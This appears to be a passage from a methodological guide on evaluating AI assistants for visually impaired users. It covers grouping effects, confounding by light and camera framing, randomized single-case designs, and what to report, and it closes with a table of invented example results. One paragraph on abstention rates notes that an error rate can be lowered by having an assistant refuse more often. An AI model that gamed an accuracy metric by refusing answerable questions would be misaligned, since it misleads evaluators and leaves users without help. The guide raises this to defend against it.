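Researchers comparing assistants can add a term for how well each assistant suits each person. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes similar terms for AI models and benchmarks, and notes that these terms can change rankings even when average performance stays the same.

A model can separate the effects of person, home and task only if they vary independently in the recordings. If every participant lives alone and cooks only at home, the model can't separate the person from the home. That would take two participants in the same household, or people who also cook somewhere else. If everyone cooks a different dish, the model can't separate the task from the person either. With 12 homes, a single random effect for each person-and-home pair is more realistic than three separate ones.

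Vision level varies between participants rather than between frames, so thousands of frames don't make up for having only four participants with low vision. Light and framing change within a session or between sessions, so the data contain more information about their effects. Researchers should include each home's average light and each session's difference from that average as separate variables in the statistical model. The second variable's estimated effect comes from comparing each kitchen with itself, which removes permanent differences between kitchens, such as worktop colour.

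Hypothesis tests from mixed models can be misleading in small studies. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect. The likelihood ratio test, a common method, produced too many false positives with 20 groups of 50 observations, even when the ICC was only 0.01 or 0.02. The Wald test with the Satterthwaite approximation avoided this but was sometimes too cautious. A t-test comparing one average per group kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5% throughout. Their simulations used continuous measurements, but one score per home is also a sensible main analysis for a simple comparison in 12 homes. Researchers can then use the mixed model to look for possible explanations.

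A coefficient for light describes an association, which may partly reflect other conditions. The researchers attributed the result in OSCAR's worst video to both the lighting and the camera angle. If the dim kitchens in a study also have badly aimed cameras, the two effects will be hard to separate, and the model can't adjust for something nobody recorded, such as a dirty lens. *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI* (2025) notes that when scans come from different datasets, a random effect for the dataset reduces this kind of confounding but can't eliminate it.

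Adjusting for too much can also hide an effect. Suppose people with no light perception get less accurate answers because they find it harder to aim the camera. If the model includes framing, the coefficient for vision level may drop to zero. A developer could then conclude that the product works equally well for everyone, when it needs to give better help with aiming. The team should fit the model with and without framing and publish both results.

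Random assignment supports stronger conclusions. If the researchers choose at random which session takes place after sunset, a consistent fall in accuracy is an effect of cooking in the evening. The cause could still be tiredness or a busier household rather than the light. To test the effect of light, they would have to switch a lamp on and off at random.

### Single-case designs for rare conditions

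Some users and conditions are too rare for these methods. Garg and colleagues left darkness, excessive brightness and obstructions out of their regressions because too few photographs had them. Researchers can often stage or collect more images of a rare condition, but they can't do the same with people. A team may find only one participant who is both deaf and blind and reads the assistant's answers on a braille display.

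A single-case design compares conditions within one person over many sessions. Suppose a participant gathers the ingredients for a meal on ten days. The researchers choose five of those days at random for her to use the assistant, and she uses her normal methods on the other five. She takes 6, 5, 7, 5 and 6 minutes with the assistant, and 9, 8, 10, 9 and 8 minutes without it, so the assistant saves her an average of three minutes.

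There are 252 ways to choose five days out of ten. If the assistant made no difference, the five assistant days would be the five fastest about 0.4% of the time, or once in 252 tries. This calculation relies on the days having been chosen at random and doesn't require her times to be independent or to follow a bell curve. Five days without the assistant followed by five days with it would be much weaker evidence, since she might have got faster with practice.

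Alternating days with and without the assistant doesn't work if its effects carry over to the days without it, for example because it has taught the participant where everything is. In that case, researchers can use a multiple-baseline design with three or four people. Each person starts with their usual methods and receives the assistant at a different, randomly chosen time. If each person improves just after their own start date, a coincidence such as a software update or a change of season is unlikely to explain the improvements.

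These designs can show that an assistant helped a particular person, which may be what that person or a rehabilitation service needs to know, but not what share of deafblind people would benefit. Researchers should repeat the test with others where possible and publish every session, including those of people who got worse.

### What to report besides the average

Researchers should present each person's results first, in a plot or an anonymous table, because an average of 80% could mean 80% for everyone or 95% for most people and 35% for a few. With very few participants, even an anonymous row can identify someone, so researchers may have to leave out age or diagnosis. Miller also recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of questions. For example, "549 answers from 20 people" shows readers that the answers are grouped by person.

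The worst conditions need their own results, with counts. In the diary study, GPT-4o gave false information in 31.8% of its replies to questions about where something was, one of the highest rates for any type of question. But people asked only some 20 such questions, so the interval runs from roughly 16% to 53% even before allowing for grouping. The worst of several small categories also tends to look worse than it is, because bad luck helps put it last. Before the test, researchers can name the conditions they expect to be hardest, and they can treat any other conditions that do badly as something to check in the next test.

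As with live help, researchers should count minor, serious and dangerous errors separately. They should report a confidence interval even when a count is zero. If an assistant makes no dangerous errors in n independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 549 answers that is 0.5%, or 2.4% if a design effect of 4.4 applies.

The error rate depends on whether the denominator includes questions the assistant did not answer. GPT-4o's false-answer rate rises from 22.2% to 26.1% (122 of 468) when technical failures and the questions it declined or ignored are excluded. The first rate shows how often someone who asks a question gets a false answer, and the second shows how far to trust a reply. Publishing both makes it harder for a developer to lower the error rate by having the assistant refuse more often.

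Missing data can also depend on the person. The diary study had 105 entries without a completed survey, and 33 of them came from one participant, more than half of her 62 entries. Average satisfaction was 4.13, but it would have been 3.5 if every missing rating had been 1, and 4.3 if every one had been 5. That range is wide, but all of it is above the middle of the scale.

The table gives a short format for reporting, with invented results from a test of a kitchen assistant.

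| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System and dates | Exact model version; sessions from March to May |
| Sample | 24 people, 48 sessions, 1,200 answerable questions |
| Average accuracy | 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%, allowing for grouping by person) |
| Results per person | Median 83%, lowest 52%; 5 of 24 people below 70% |
| Worst condition named in advance | Evening, with the worktop partly out of view: 42 of 72 correct (58%), from 9 people |
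| False answers by severity | 92 minor, 55 serious, 9 dangerous; the dangerous ones affected 4 people |
| Abstentions | 72 of 1,200 answerable questions (6%); 96 of 150 unanswerable ones (64%) |
| Missing data | 3 of 27 recruits withdrew, 2 of them because the camera was uncomfortable |
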